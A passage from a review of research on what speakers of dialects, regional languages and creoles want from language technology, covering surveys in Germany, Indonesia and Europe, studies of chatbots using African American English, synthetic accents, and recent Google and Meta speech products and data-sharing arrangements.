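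Al Kautsar and colleagues used a separate scoring rule for translation. Respondents ticked the directions of translation they considered important, and three or more ticks counted as "very important", one or two as "important" and none as "not important". The rule could overstate mild interest, since one tick was enough for "important", and understate strong need, since someone who badly needed only one direction could not be counted as "very important". Translation's second place is therefore less certain than it looks.

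Of all 861 people, 72% wanted translation from regional languages into Indonesian, 53% wanted the reverse and 48% wanted translation between regional languages. Another 43% wanted translation from regional into foreign languages, but only 4% wanted it from foreign into regional ones. German dialect speakers also preferred translation from dialect into standard German over other translation directions.

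### East and west, stable and endangered

Respondents from the eastern provinces were keener on every tool, especially assistants. So were speakers of endangered languages, although the label is misleading. Al Kautsar and colleagues took their levels of endangerment from Ethnologue, a catalogue of the world's languages, and their "endangered" group includes languages that Ethnologue calls "vigorous", meaning that all generations speak them and will probably continue to. The "stable" group consists of languages used in work, the media, schools or publishing. The result is therefore better evidence that people want tools more when their language has little institutional support than that they want them more when it is dying.

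Speakers of languages that parents no longer pass on were much less enthusiastic. The 17 respondents in this group gave grammar checkers 0.451 and speech recognition 0.490, though they rated search about as highly as everyone else did. Al Kautsar and colleagues suggest that people stop wanting tools once they no longer see a practical use for the language. An official told them that only five pairs of siblings in the Beilel community still know some of its language, and that the community has declined government offers to revive it. The explanation may be right for Beilel, but 12 of the 17 respondents spoke Hakka, a Chinese language with tens of millions of speakers outside Indonesia, so their answers are poor evidence about dying languages.

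Preferences also differed between dialects of Javanese. Speakers of the Pandhalungan dialect rated assistants higher than speakers of Arekan or Mataraman did, but were less interested in translation. Mataraman speakers prioritized search. All three are dialects of East Java, which had only 112 respondents, so these groups must be small and the differences could be due to chance. Al Kautsar and colleagues found similar differences among Bugis dialects, could not explain them, and recommend talking to the speakers.

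Of the respondents, 92.6% were enthusiastic about technology for their regional language, although 36.3% had some worries. Only 11% objected to researchers collecting public posts or recordings in regional languages from social media.

### Four European languages and Alsatian

The older European surveys asked mainly how people used their languages online and what stopped them. *The DLDP Survey on Digital Use and Usability of EU Regional and Minority Languages* (Soria, Quochi and Russo, 2018) collected answers in the summer of 2016 from 427 speakers of Basque, 202 of Breton, 156 of Karelian (a relative of Finnish) and 516 of Sardinian. Among the respondents, 96% of Basque speakers, 89% of Breton speakers, 72% of Sardinian speakers and 56% of Karelian speakers used their language for emails and messages.

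The obstacles also differed by language. Basque speakers had plenty of software in their language, but a third of them found Spanish tools easier, partly because the Basque versions were harder to find and install. Some Karelian speakers did not know how to change their keyboard settings. Sardinian needs no special keyboard, but many speakers doubted that they could write it properly. Across the survey, people also said they feared that readers would misunderstand or tease them.

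Some of the tools that respondents said they lacked already existed. Sardinian had dictionaries, spellcheckers and a translation system, and almost half of the respondents did not know that it had a Wikipedia. Survey answers about missing tools therefore depend partly on how well existing tools are publicised.

Soria and colleagues did not rank the tools that people wanted. Blaschke and colleagues, summarising the detailed reports on the four languages, say that where spellcheckers and translation were unavailable, more respondents considered them desirable than did not. The proportions varied between languages.

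These were unusually committed speakers. The Digital Language Diversity Project, which ran the survey, recruited most of them through language associations and institutional contacts, and 19% of the Breton respondents said they contributed to the Breton Wikipedia, which can't be typical of a language with 200,000 speakers. The project nevertheless concluded in *New survey shows demand for urgent digital development* (2017) that speakers of lesser-used languages want to live in their language "in every aspect of their life". Among German dialect speakers surveyed, only 43% wanted to use their dialect in all areas of life, even though more than a third were activists.

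*The use of Karelian online* (Moshnikov, 2022) reports a later survey of 161 Karelian speakers, 40% of whom used the language online every day. Facebook and Instagram were the most popular platforms, whereas in 2016 almost all use of Karelian on social networks was on Facebook. Different people answered the two surveys, so this may not be a real change.

Alsatian is closer to the German dialects. It belongs to the same Alemannic group as Swiss German and has no standard spelling, but its speakers live in France and learn to write in French. Millour (2019), in *Getting to Know the Speakers*, ran an online survey partly to learn how speakers might help build resources for the language, and received 1,224 answers within two months. According to Blaschke and colleagues, Alsatian speakers also tended to want spellcheckers and translation. Swiss respondents had little interest in spellcheckers.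 The two groups may differ because someone in Zurich who doesn't want to write dialect can write a closely related language, while someone in Strasbourg has to switch to French.

### Thirty-seven creole speakers

Creoles are languages that grew out of close contact between several others, often through slavery. Many people still look down on them as bad English or bad French. For *What a Creole Wants, What a Creole Needs* (2022), Lent, Ogueji and colleagues spoke to experts on several creoles and surveyed 37 speakers recruited through Twitter and Reddit. Thirty-five answered in English and two in French.

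Speech recognition and speech synthesis were the most popular tools, as one might expect for languages that people speak more than they write. The main exceptions were endangered creoles, whose speakers cared more about revival. Translation from English or French into Louisiana Creole, for example, could give learners something to read.

Opinions on spellcheckers differed between communities. Speakers of Haitian Creole, which has had its own language academy since 2014, mostly welcomed them. Nigerian Pidgin speakers did not want spellcheckers because they value being able to vary how they write. When some creole speakers wrote to friends, software for English or another prestige language kept making unwanted "corrections" to their creole words.

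Speakers of Hawaiian Pidgin could hardly think of a use for separate tools, since nearly all of them also speak good English. They did complain that satellite navigation misunderstood their accents and couldn't pronounce local street names. An English system that could handle local accents and street names would be more useful to them than one that worked only in Pidgin. This would take less work than building a new assistant, but a developer who asked only whether they wanted tools in Pidgin could easily miss the need.

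Lent and colleagues conclude that demand depends largely on how well a community knows the local prestige language. Few Haitians speak French, so most need technology in Haitian Creole for everyday life. Social acceptance also matters. Most people in Aruba and Singapore also know a prestige language, but speakers of Papiamento in Aruba are more likely to welcome tools than speakers of Singlish, Singapore's colloquial English. Papiamento has official recognition in Aruba, while Singapore's government has discouraged the use of Singlish.

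This is a plausible account of why communities differ, but the survey is too small to test it. It covered 37 people across several creoles and at least six parts of the world, so the views attributed to one community may come from a handful of speakers and an expert or two. Lent and colleagues give no counts of who wanted which tool. There is some further evidence on spellcheckers from Mauritius, where Millour surveyed 144 creole speakers. Blaschke and colleagues report that more of them wanted spellcheckers and translation than did not.

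### What the surveys allow one to compare

| Speakers | Language of the questionnaire | What the researchers asked | Most wanted | Least wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German dialects, 2023 (327) | German | How useful would each of 13 tools be for your dialect? | Assistant that understands dialect | Spellchecker |
| Indonesian regional languages, 2024 (811) | Indonesian | How important is each of six tools? | Search engine | Assistant |
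| Basque, Breton, Karelian and Sardinian, 2016 (1,301) | The four languages | How do you use the language online, and what prevents you? | No ranking, but more for than against spellcheckers and translation | No ranking |
| Alsatian, 2019 (1,224) | Not reported | How do you use the language online, and what do you need? | No ranking, but more for than against spellcheckers and translation | No ranking |
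| Karelian, 2021 (161) | Karelian | How do you use the language online, and what would help? | No ranking | No ranking |
| Several creoles, published 2022 (37) | English or French | How do you use the language with technology, and what do you want? | Speech recognition and synthesis | No ranking, but spellcheckers disputed |

Only the German and Indonesian surveys have scores for each tool, and these scores are not directly comparable. The German score for assistants, 3.75 out of 5, converts to 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1, close to the Indonesian 0.664, but the German scale had a neutral midpoint and the Indonesian one had no neutral option. The German survey also asked how useful a tool would be for the dialect, while most of the Indonesian questions were about the respondent's own needs.

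The surveys also asked about the tools differently. German respondents rated assistants separately from chatbots, and systems that understand dialect separately from systems that answer in it, which made four versions. Al Kautsar and colleagues asked a single question about a "regional language digital assistant", with chatbots, Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant as examples. An Indonesian who wanted a phone to understand Javanese but answer in Indonesian could not record that preference. The tool ranked first in the German survey was the most popular of the four versions, whereas the item ranked last in the Indonesian survey covered all four.

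It is safer to compare tools within one survey, or to compare groups who answered the same question. Even the ranking of the tools is only roughly comparable between countries.

### Why assistants came first in Germany and last in Indonesia

Of all 861 Indonesian respondents, 72% called assistants important or very important, and 71% of the German respondents favoured assistants that understand dialect. The two groups differed more on other tools. Three-quarters of the Indonesians considered a grammar checker important, while only a quarter of the Germans favoured a spellchecker. For search engines, the figures were 94% and 43%. The different scales probably exaggerate these gaps, but they can hardly account for all of them. The main question is therefore why Indonesians wanted so many other tools as well.

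Lack of experience can't explain why assistants scored lowest of the six tools, although Al Kautsar and colleagues suggest that it does. About 79% of the respondents had used an assistant, slightly more than had used speech recognition (77%), a grammar checker (75%) or speech synthesis (73%). Even among people who had used the tool in question, assistants scored lowest, at 0.705. People who had never used an assistant gave it only 0.509, but familiarity raised the scores of the other tools too.

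Familiarity with a tool doesn't explain the German ranking either. Blaschke and colleagues cite a European survey by Way and others that found translation, search engines and spelling or grammar checkers to be the most widely used language tools, but German dialect speakers were lukewarm about dialect versions of all three. They apparently judged whether a tool would be useful in dialect rather than whether they liked it in Standard German.

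Command of the standard language explains the German results better than the Indonesian ones. People in Germany can easily type in Standard German, so they have more use for dialect support in speech. Some respondents there also doubted that a search in dialect would find anything useful. But the Indonesian respondents knew their standard language well too. They filled in a long questionnaire in Indonesian, and 83% had at least an undergraduate education, so they could have searched in Indonesian and presumably did.

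Education is a rough guide to how well Indonesians know Indonesian, so the survey can also be used to test whether people with a weaker command of the standard language want more tools in their own. If they do, less educated respondents should give higher scores to both assistants and translation. Respondents who had stopped at senior high school gave assistants 0.679, compared with 0.644 from those with postgraduate education, but they gave translation 0.721, compared with 0.765. Everyone in this comparison had finished senior high school, however, so it can't show what people who barely know Indonesian would want. Weaker command of the standard explains demand better in Haiti and Hawaii than in Germany and Indonesia.

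Whether a language has a written norm best explains the disagreement over spellcheckers. People have tried to standardise both Low German and Haitian Creole, and speakers of both tended to want spellcheckers. In Indonesia, 73% of respondents said they often saw their regional language in writing, and 62% could write it. Most German respondents, by contrast, opposed a standard spelling.

The differences between groups within Indonesia give this explanation little support. Speakers of stable languages gave grammar checkers 0.684, compared with 0.740 from speakers of "endangered" languages. The explanation would lead us to expect the reverse, because the stable languages include those with standardised writing and a place in schools. Grammar checkers did have a larger lead over assistants in the stable group (0.042 against 0.017), but that difference is tiny. Alsatian also fits the explanation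 poorly, because it has no standard spelling and its speakers still tended to want a spellchecker. People may want one because they have a norm to follow, or because they're losing the language and would like help with writing it.

Recruitment may also have affected the ranking. German activists were significantly keener than other respondents on translation, speech synthesis, spellcheckers and search engines, but not on assistants that only have to understand dialect. Those assistants would therefore rank lower in a sample with more activists, even if support for them were the same. Al Kautsar and colleagues recruited through language teachers and ambassadors for regional languages, who are probably similar to the activists. The questionnaire had no question about activism, so the scores can't be recalculated without activists. Recruitment can't fully explain the ranking, since even the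 German activists were lukewarm about spellcheckers.

The technologies at the top and bottom of the Indonesian list may also be more similar than their ranks suggest. When respondents chose what they would use a regional-language assistant for, 70% picked searching for information, more than any other purpose, while 60% picked help with learning and only 22% picked asking about their health. People now ask chatbots many of the questions they used to type into Google, so an assistant that answered questions in Javanese would meet much of the demand for a Javanese search engine.

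### Who could not take part

The people who most need these tools are largely missing from the surveys. Nearly all of the Indonesian respondents used a computer or smartphone regularly, and all but one had at least a senior high school education. Al Kautsar and colleagues chose Indonesian for the questionnaire because 94% of the population understands the language. The other 6%, about 17 million people, could not fill in the questionnaire, and they also cannot search in Indonesian or read an official website.

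The creole survey has the same problem, but more severely. Lent and colleagues argue that Haitians need tools in Haitian Creole because few of them know French, but a Haitian who knew neither French nor English could not answer the questionnaire. They acknowledge that their social media posts excluded such people. Their evidence of what Haitians want must therefore come from experts and from Haitians who need the tools less than most.

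Soria and colleagues avoided this by writing their questionnaire in Basque, Breton, three varieties of Karelian and Sardinian. This made the questionnaire harder for speakers who don't read their language easily, and many of the Sardinians who did answer were unsure of their written Sardinian. The researchers also sought out people with digital skills, because they thought it obvious why people without those skills did not use their language online. That was reasonable for a study of existing habits, but it leaves out people who might use a phone more if they could talk to it.

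These omissions could change the ranking as well as the percentages. A teacher in Surabaya can look up vaccine information in Indonesian, so she may see a Javanese search engine as something the language deserves. Her grandmother, if she speaks only Javanese and reads little, would need a system that understood her speech and answered aloud in Javanese, so she might well rank an assistant first. Researchers would have to interview her in person, in Javanese, and none of these surveys was conducted that way. The surveys also leave out speakers of Arabic dialects and of India's regional languages, and cover Africa only through creoles.

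## When speakers want a machine to answer in their dialect

The German dialect speakers surveyed in 2023 generally preferred tools that understand dialect to tools that answer in it, but most had never read or heard such answers. Other researchers have asked people when they would want dialect output or have shown them examples of it, mostly in studies of African American English (AAE).

### Seven situations

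Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, asked 104 Black Americans how a language model should write in seven situations. In five of them, the model would be talking to the user. In the other two, it would be completing the user's own emails or text messages. These are the numbers of people who chose each answer:

| Situation | Always mainstream English | Let the user switch | Detect the user's variety and adapt | Always AAE | No preference |
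|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text messages | 22 | 34 | 34 | 7 | 7 |
| Household assistant | 27 | 32 | 15 | 20 | 10 |
| Personal assistant | 30 | 35 | 21 | 13 | 5 |
| Professional assistant | 35 | 39 | 14 | 7 | 9 |
| Educational avatar | 40 | 36 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| Customer service chatbot | 43 | 22 | 16 | 12 | 11 |
| Email | 72 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 3 |

In every situation, more than half of the respondents wanted either mainstream English or a switch, though those who wanted a switch were at least open to AAE. The number who accepted some AAE, whether always, on request or by automatic detection, was 75 for text messages, 69 for a personal assistant and 67 for a household assistant, but only 50 for customer service and 29 for email.

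Setting matters more than the type of software. Autocomplete does the same job in emails and text messages, but 72 people wanted it always to use mainstream English in emails, while only 22 wanted this in text messages.

Speakers preferred a switch to automatic detection everywhere except in text messages, where the two tied. If someone has begun a message to a cousin in AAE, the software has little need to guess which dialect to continue in. An assistant that infers from a few typed words which dialect its user wants to be answered in may guess wrong, and the user may find it presumptuous even when it guesses right.

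The respondents came from an online research platform, and 81 of the 104 had attended college. Black Americans who use mainstream English less often at work or school might answer differently.

### AAE from a chatbot

Sandoval and colleagues also tested whether models could write convincing AAE. They showed GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 and Mixtral a few examples of authentic AAE, then had them continue the openings of real passages from tweets and from interviews with Black Americans. Then 228 Black Americans rated these continuations and the real ones without knowing which were which. They judged the models' AAE about as authentic as transcripts of Black Americans' speech and did not consider it mocking or offensive.

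This shows that models from 2024 could write plausible AAE when given good examples, but it is weaker evidence that people want to hear AAE from a machine. One question asked annotators whether they would be offended if a chatbot said this, but the passages read like a person's own story or tweet rather than a customer service answer.

In *Finding A Voice* (Finch, Paek and colleagues, 2025), speakers of African American English (AAE) preferred a chatbot that used standard English. Llama 3.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o rewrote the chatbot's side of 100 ready-made conversations about shopping, healthcare, education and similar subjects, using light, medium or heavy AAE. Twelve university students who had grown up around AAE and used it frequently then rated the conversations. The standard English version scored best on every quality, with especially large leads for trustworthiness and for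 suiting the chatbot's role.

The more African American English a chatbot used, the worse it did. The heavy versions contained more than three pronunciation respellings per reply, such as "han'" for "hand". Finch and colleagues suspect that these made the replies look exaggerated. They had asked the models to write like a middle-aged African American woman, but raters commented that most of the output sounded like a young man. Even the heavy versions scored towards the inoffensive end of the scale, so offence was not the main problem.

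*Not Like Us, Hunty* (Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment that measured what people did as well as what they said. The researchers showed 498 Black American AAE speakers two short videos and asked hard questions about details, such as the colour of a woman's watch. For each question, a simulated chatbot offered to help, using AAE for one video and standard English for the other. Participants could accept its answer or work out their own. They had to decide before seeing the answer, so they could judge only by the wording of the offer, such as how friendly or confident it sounded.

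People relied slightly less on the chatbot that used AAE than on the other one, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The table gives the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one. The figures cover the roughly 400 participants who recognised that the first chatbot was using AAE.

| Measure | Advantage of standard English |
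|---|---|
| Accepting the chatbot's answers | 0.12 |
| Trust | 0.19 |
| Satisfaction | 0.20 |
| Less frustration | 0.21 |
| Preference when choosing between the two | 0.44 |

Basoah and colleagues attribute the preference for the standard chatbot mainly to the AAE chatbot's inability to use AAE naturally or respectfully. The participants' comments only partly support this. The researchers labelled 15.6% of the comments as praising the standard chatbot for being easy to understand and 11.6% as mentioning its formality. They labelled only 3.4% as calling the AAE unnatural and 1.4% as calling it disrespectful, while 8.8% said it resonated with them. One person liked the AAE chatbot because "Her answers felt more like me talking", while another said it sounded like a joke.

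The AAE itself may have been at fault. The researchers kept a phrase if at least four out of five people identified it as AAE, but a phrase can pass that check and still sound wrong to someone who speaks AAE.

The chatbot had no reason to use AAE in either experiment. Basoah and colleagues wrote their questions in standard English. Finch and colleagues converted only the chatbot's side of each conversation, so the imaginary customer or patient wrote in standard English and got AAE back, which would be odd between people too. Nobody could turn the AAE on or off, although a switch was the most popular choice for all three kinds of assistant in the survey. The experiments are good tests of a chatbot that uses AAE unasked, but they don't show how people would react to one that used it on request.

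### Accents and synthetic voices

The results differed when Finch and colleagues had a speech synthesiser read the conversations aloud, copying the voice of an African American speaker from a recorded interview. The eight students who rated this version preferred the African American voice to a standard American one, as long as the wording was close to standard English. The African American voice with fully standard wording scored highest on comprehension, ease of communication and willingness to use the chatbot. With light AAE wording, that voice still made the chatbot seem warmer and more like the listener than the standard voice did. Heavy AAE again lowered the scores.

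One likely reason is that a voice can convey an accent without any odd spelling. A reader who sees "han'" notices that somebody has deliberately marked the word as dialect, but a listener just hears "hand" as many people say it. The result is uncertain because each accent had only one voice, so the listeners may simply have liked that speaker. They also found the African American voice slightly more natural but less clear.

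For many accents, commercial services do not yet offer a voice that speakers would recognise. In *It's not a representation of me*, Michel, Kaur and colleagues (2025) studied two such services, Speechify and ElevenLabs, as they stood in 2024. They played voices to 250 people whose accents matched the services' labels and asked them to identify the accent. The table shows how often the listeners' answers matched the label.

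| Label | Speechify | ElevenLabs |
|---|---|---|
| American | 98% | 100% |
| British | 90% | 82% |
| Australian | 81% | 0% |
| African | 78% | 10% |
| Indian | 67% | 12% |

Most people who heard the mislabelled ElevenLabs voices thought they were British or American. ElevenLabs still scored higher than Speechify for naturalness and intelligibility. A company that tested only for quality could conclude that its Australian voices were about as good as its American ones, although no Australian in the survey recognised them as Australian.

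Michel and colleagues also interviewed 26 people. One said a familiar voice gave "a sense of belonging", and another said a local accent would make them trust AI more. A third said most people in their country struggled to understand the accents available. But an interviewee with an Indian accent avoided a voice assistant's only Indian voice because it sounded nothing like them and sometimes felt "like mockery". A wider choice might have helped, and Google's regional voices are one attempt to provide it.

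Cloning a user's voice might avoid the problem of a single stock accent. In a second survey of 250 people, listeners rated how well clones reproduced a speaker's accent. Speechify averaged 69% and ElevenLabs 78.5%. When the interviewees heard clones of themselves, several found that Speechify had flattened their accents. Some did not mind, and a few said they might use a clone to give a presentation, partly because it sounded so polished. People who want a machine to answer them in their own accent may still prefer a more standard one when it speaks on their behalf.

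### How much dialect to use

People may want a machine to use their variety more sparingly than they do themselves. Oh and colleagues asked linguists and other native speakers of the nine national varieties of English in their study which grammatical features a chatbot should use in its replies. Depending on the variety, respondents rejected up to 90% of the features listed in eWAVE, the atlas of English grammar. All agreed, for instance, that people often put "like" in the middle of a sentence and that a chatbot should not.

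The researchers then made two dialect versions of each reply, one with the full range of features that a user might use and one with only those considered suitable for a machine. In an Australian English reply about where to eat on a road trip, the full version includes the phrase "give youse a real taste" of the local food, while the lighter one has "you" instead of "youse". Both contain Australian vocabulary and spelling. For each of six varieties, three native speakers compared the two versions. On average, they preferred the lighter version in 81% of pairs and the full version in 4%. The preference for the lighter version was almost unanimous for Irish English (99%) but much weaker for Indian English (53%).

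This is strong evidence against copying the user's grammar, but it doesn't show that people want dialect replies at all, because neither version was in plain American English. The lighter version also wasn't always very light. The Australian example still began "That there sounds like an exciting adventure!", a phrasing many Australians would find unfamiliar.

### Respect or mimicry

People who favour dialect output see it partly as a matter of respect. In their view, a machine that understands AAE but always answers in standard English reinforces what many speakers were taught at school, that their own variety is not good enough for serious business. They also see it as a matter of access, since a listener in Lagos may follow a Nigerian voice more easily than an American one. On this view, an assistant that speaks only the standard isn't neutral, because its makers have chosen a variety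 that suits some users much better than others.

Opponents think a machine can only imitate a dialect, and that outsiders have often imitated dialects as a form of ridicule. One participant in the video experiment disliked the idea of AI using AAE, "especially if it is being programmed by someone who isn't Black". Another worry is that if millions of people hear one synthetic version of a dialect, it may come to count as the correct one, even though nobody in the community chose it. German dialect speakers who opposed a standard spelling were similarly worried about losing local variation.

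Some people hold parts of both views. Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *Should AI Mimic People?*, interviewed 13 Black Americans and watched them use writing tools such as ChatGPT and Google Docs. The participants found it hurtful when the tools failed to recognise names and expressions common among Black Americans. They were also uncomfortable when a tool tried to write AAE, because it seemed to be making assumptions about them and they wondered where those assumptions came from. A tool that accepted AAE without trying to write it would address both complaints.

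A switch that lets users choose AAE would remove much of the remaining disagreement, because people who want it could have it without imposing it on anyone else. The software would not have to infer anyone's race or background from their spelling. This would also avoid many mistakes, since even the best models Oh and colleagues tested often misidentified a user's variety of English. The setting would need to be easy to change, because the same person may want AAE in a text message and mainstream English in an email an hour later.

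Better accuracy would also answer some of the objections, because models still tend to exaggerate when they imitate how a group talks. *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?* (2026) reports an experiment in which four models completed texts from Reddit and YouTube communities of different social status. The models adjusted their style only slightly, often produced an approximation or a caricature, and imitated higher-status people more successfully. A developer who wants to avoid caricature has good reason to start with light use of dialect, a natural voice and advice from speakers.

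But neither a switch nor better accuracy would satisfy everyone. Basoah and colleagues suggest that some people object because using AAE claims membership in a community, and a machine can't be a member. If so, a perfect imitation might bother them more than a clumsy one. They could leave the feature off, but they would still know that a company was selling an imitation of how their families talk.

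Supporters of dialect output can reply that current preferences partly reflect what people are used to. Finch and colleagues suggest that AAE speakers may expect standard English from technology because they have rarely heard anything else, and that exposure could change this. Some comments in the video experiment do seem to reflect the low status of AAE. One participant thought the standard English chatbot sounded intelligent and that the AAE one did not seem to know "how to speak proper English". The participant who objected to non-Black programmers also disliked the AAE chatbot, but for nearly the opposite reason.

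The exposure argument is plausible, but it also gives developers a convenient way to discount any answer that goes against dialect output. None of these studies had people use a chatbot in their own variety for long enough to find out whether they came to like it. Until one does, it seems wrong to make AAE the default for people who say they don't want it, and equally wrong to cite their answers as a reason to deny it to the fifth of respondents who wanted a household assistant to always use it.

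### Dialects with a different history

The results for AAE do not fully carry over to other varieties, even within the United States. Basoah and colleagues repeated their video experiment with 487 speakers of Queer slang, the words and phrases of LGBTQ+ communities. This group had no overall preference between the two chatbots. They felt more connected to the one that used slang but found the standard one less frustrating. The researchers note that many people learn AAE from their families as children, whereas most pick up Queer slang later. That might make an imitation of AAE feel more personal, but the experiment did not test this.

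Dialect has high prestige in German-speaking Switzerland, and the history of racial mockery has no close parallel there, so a Swiss user would have less reason to hear a dialect-speaking machine as an insult. She might be more critical of its accuracy, however, because she would notice a dialect from the wrong town, and models have less Swiss German than English to learn from. Speakers of Low German, many of whom hope to keep it alive, were keener than other German respondents on chatbots that answer in dialect.

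Setting probably influences preferences in other communities too, though the settings that matter will differ. Black Americans distinguished between formal and casual writing. The Swiss custom is largely to speak dialect and write Standard German, so a Swiss assistant might do well to do the same. This fits the German survey, in which dialect answers were more popular from voice assistants than from chatbots. The eight students who liked an African American voice with standard wording gave a similar answer in a very different community. The percentages can't be transferred, however, so a developer in Zurich can't infer from the figure of 72 out of 104 for email how many Swiss people want Standard German in theirs.

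### From preference to use

Stated preferences are a poor guide to how much people will use a dialect feature, and many people will apparently take help from a chatbot whose manner they dislike. Participants in the video experiment fairly clearly preferred the standard chatbot (0.44) but were only very slightly more likely to accept its answers (0.12). People did rely somewhat more on whichever chatbot they preferred. Satisfaction with a chatbot was also loosely correlated with reliance on it, at 0.29 for the AAE version and 0.38 for the standard one.

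The experiment is still weak evidence about everyday use. Participants spent a few minutes on trivial questions, and a chatbot that seems charming for that long may become tiresome within days. One Queer participant made this point about slang, saying that even people who use it don't talk like that all the time. A voice that sounds strange at first could also become familiar.

The survey answers are even weaker evidence of actual use. People can ask for a switch without committing to use it, and some of the 32 who wanted one on a household assistant may never touch it. They may want the option for a grandparent, or think that AAE should be in the menu. If a company offered the switch, its records would show how many people turned it on, in which settings, and whether they left it on after a month.

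## What is on offer, and the dispute over who should build it

On 16 November 2026, Google began adding 66 regional voices to its Gemini app, covering American, British and Indian English, Hindi, Brazilian Portuguese, Indonesian and Korean. Hall (2026), in *Wey aye, man*, counts ten British voices, including Geordie (from Newcastle), Scouse (Liverpool) and Brummie (Birmingham). In 2023, German dialect speakers ranked an assistant that understands dialect as their top wish, which the launch meets only if Gemini also understands more dialect than it did before.

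### What Google and Meta have released

Every change that Keverenge (2026) describes in *Google expands Gemini’s voice options with 66 new regional accents* affects how Gemini sounds. Google worked with native speakers to adjust pronunciation, pitch and rhythm, and tried not to exaggerate regional differences. Users pick a voice in the settings, and Gemini then uses it in spoken conversation and when reading written replies aloud. In Google's announcement, *Regional voices are rolling out in the Gemini app*, Joshi (2026) invites users to choose a "natural, local dialect", but these adjustments only change the accent, and a dialect also has its own words and grammar. Choosing the Geordie voice therefore gives a user no reason to expect Gemini to understand Geordie speech any better.

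This kind of dialect output is close to what the research on African American English (AAE) supports. The students who liked an African American voice preferred it with more or less standard wording, and people generally wanted to choose for themselves. However, Google doesn't label the voices by region, and asking Gemini which accent it is using doesn't help, so a user in Newcastle has to listen through the list. Without labels, nobody can repeat on Google's voices the test in which listeners didn't recognise ElevenLabs' "Australian" voices as Australian.

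Google had given a more ambitious demonstration in May, when Gemini Live spoke Haryanvi on stage. Haryanvi is a north Indian variety often classed as a dialect of Hindi, and Gemini used its words and grammar as well as an accent. Business Today's *Google previews regional dialect capabilities as Gemini Spark speaks Haryanvi* (2026) describes the models as trained to "speak and understand" dialects, but the demonstration showed only the speaking.

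Google has also worked on understanding speech. In August it released a separate product, Gemini 3.5 Transcribe, which recognises speech in more than 85 languages and now handles dictation in Gmail, Docs and the Gemini app. McNeal (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini 3.5 Transcribe to improve real-time dialogue*, reports that it can also handle regional accents and dialects, and gives Google's word error rates as 4% for live speech and 2.6% for recordings. These are overall averages, so they don't show how well it recognises a particular dialect such as Geordie. If nine-tenths of the test speech had an error rate of 3% and the rest had 13%, the average would still be 4%.

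Most of the other claims about input are counts of languages. Since June, voice input in the Gemini app has accepted more than 70 languages and let people mix them. A reporter for Android Authority tried Hindi mixed with some English, and it worked. By July, Gemini Live supported 25 Indian languages, including Bhojpuri, as IANS reports in *Google Launches AI Tools, Partnerships for India* (2026), up from nine in 2024, according to Google's *Bringing AI to every Indian across our products*. Google counts Bhojpuri as a separate language, although India's census groups it under Hindi.

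Google's stated aim now goes beyond raising its counts. In September, Manyika wrote in *AI for everyone in every language* (2026) that the company was building models that understand languages "exactly as they are expressed". This is much closer to what the German respondents asked for than a new set of voices. But the numbers Google advertises are still easier to find for output than for understanding. *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate* (Li and Crew, 2026), which describes Google's newest release, mentions more than 2,000 voices.

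In September, Meta released its own speech recogniser, Muse Voice Transcribe, trained on more than 70 languages (Stasimioti, 2026, *Meta Latest Lab With Real-Time Multilingual Transcription*). We can't tell from that number whether "German" includes the dialect spoken in Bern. Translation coverage is easier to judge because tools list the varieties they support. Platzgummer and colleagues' survey of Kurdish tools found that Google and Microsoft both translate Central and Northern Kurdish, but neither translates Southern Kurdish, Laki, Zazaki or Hawrami.

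### Who holds the recordings

Public and community projects have mostly produced recordings, which other people use to build tools. The projects share the recordings on quite different terms.

Common Voice, run by the Mozilla Foundation, asks volunteers to record sentences and check one another's recordings. Mozilla has traditionally released the recordings under a public-domain dedication, so anyone can use them, including companies that sell products built with them and give nothing back. The volunteers have consented to this, but they have no say afterwards in how the recordings are used.

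Howard University, a historically Black university in Washington, DC, made a different arrangement with Google. In 2025 the two announced that they had collected about 600 hours of AAE speech from people in 32 states. Howard owns the recordings and decides who may license them, and Google may use them to improve its products. This gives real control to the university, though not to the speakers themselves. AAE speakers elsewhere had mostly said they would contribute recordings if asked, and at least one expected payment.

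In Africa, Google and local research institutions released WAXAL in February 2026, an open collection of more than 11,000 hours of speech in 21 languages, according to Condia's *WAXAL to help AI speak vernacular*. The collection has since grown to 27 languages, and Google told Techpoint Africa that it plans to work directly with the Masakhane African Languages Hub. Although these are languages rather than dialects, a speech recogniser for any of them also has to handle its dialects. TechCabal's *How Google wants to teach AI Africa's 2,000 languages* (2026) reports that UGSpeechData, a Ghanaian project, produced over 5,000 hours of speech, which later made possible a maternal health chatbot in local languages and work on the speech of stroke survivors.

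The Indian counterpart is Project Vaani, run with the Indian Institute of Science. Google Research calls it one of the largest datasets of Indian dialects ever made. One of the people it features says that in India the language changes every four miles. The tests in Italy showed roughly the same pattern, which suggests that projects should choose speakers by place as well as by language.

Open licences and community control can conflict. Platzgummer and colleagues describe a vicious circle in Kurdish, where researchers, diaspora groups and companies collect data but often don't publish it. Nobody can build on the unpublished work, so nobody invests in more. There are only about 10 hours of audio for Southern Kurdish and 2 each for Laki and Zazaki, compared with 200 for Central Kurdish. A community that withholds its two hours of recordings to stop companies using them also stops students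 who might have made something useful with them. Howard's arrangement is one solution, because an owner can license the recordings free of charge to some users and charge or refuse others. But it requires an institution with lawyers, and Laki has no institutional support.

### Scale or speakers first

Large companies' tools are already on people's phones. The companies can also add varieties quickly, as Google did in India, whereas a project that begins by asking each community what it wants may take years over one variety. Platzgummer and colleagues criticise the large companies as the main enforcers of standard language, but accept that only they have the computing power to close the gap. They add that the companies now have commercial reasons to try, because English tools are getting harder to improve, the markets for the biggest languages are saturated, and the next billion users speak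 other languages.

The objection is that companies will take what they need and leave. Platzgummer and colleagues expect commercial development to remain mostly "extractive", a charge they share with Ramponi, who in 2024 called for technology centred on speakers. They also draw on Bird, a linguist who in 2020 called for speech technology to be decolonised. Bird was partly criticising his own field. Linguists have long set out to "save" endangered languages by recording their words and grammar as data. That data is now also used to develop AI, and the speakers who supply it don't decide what it is used for.

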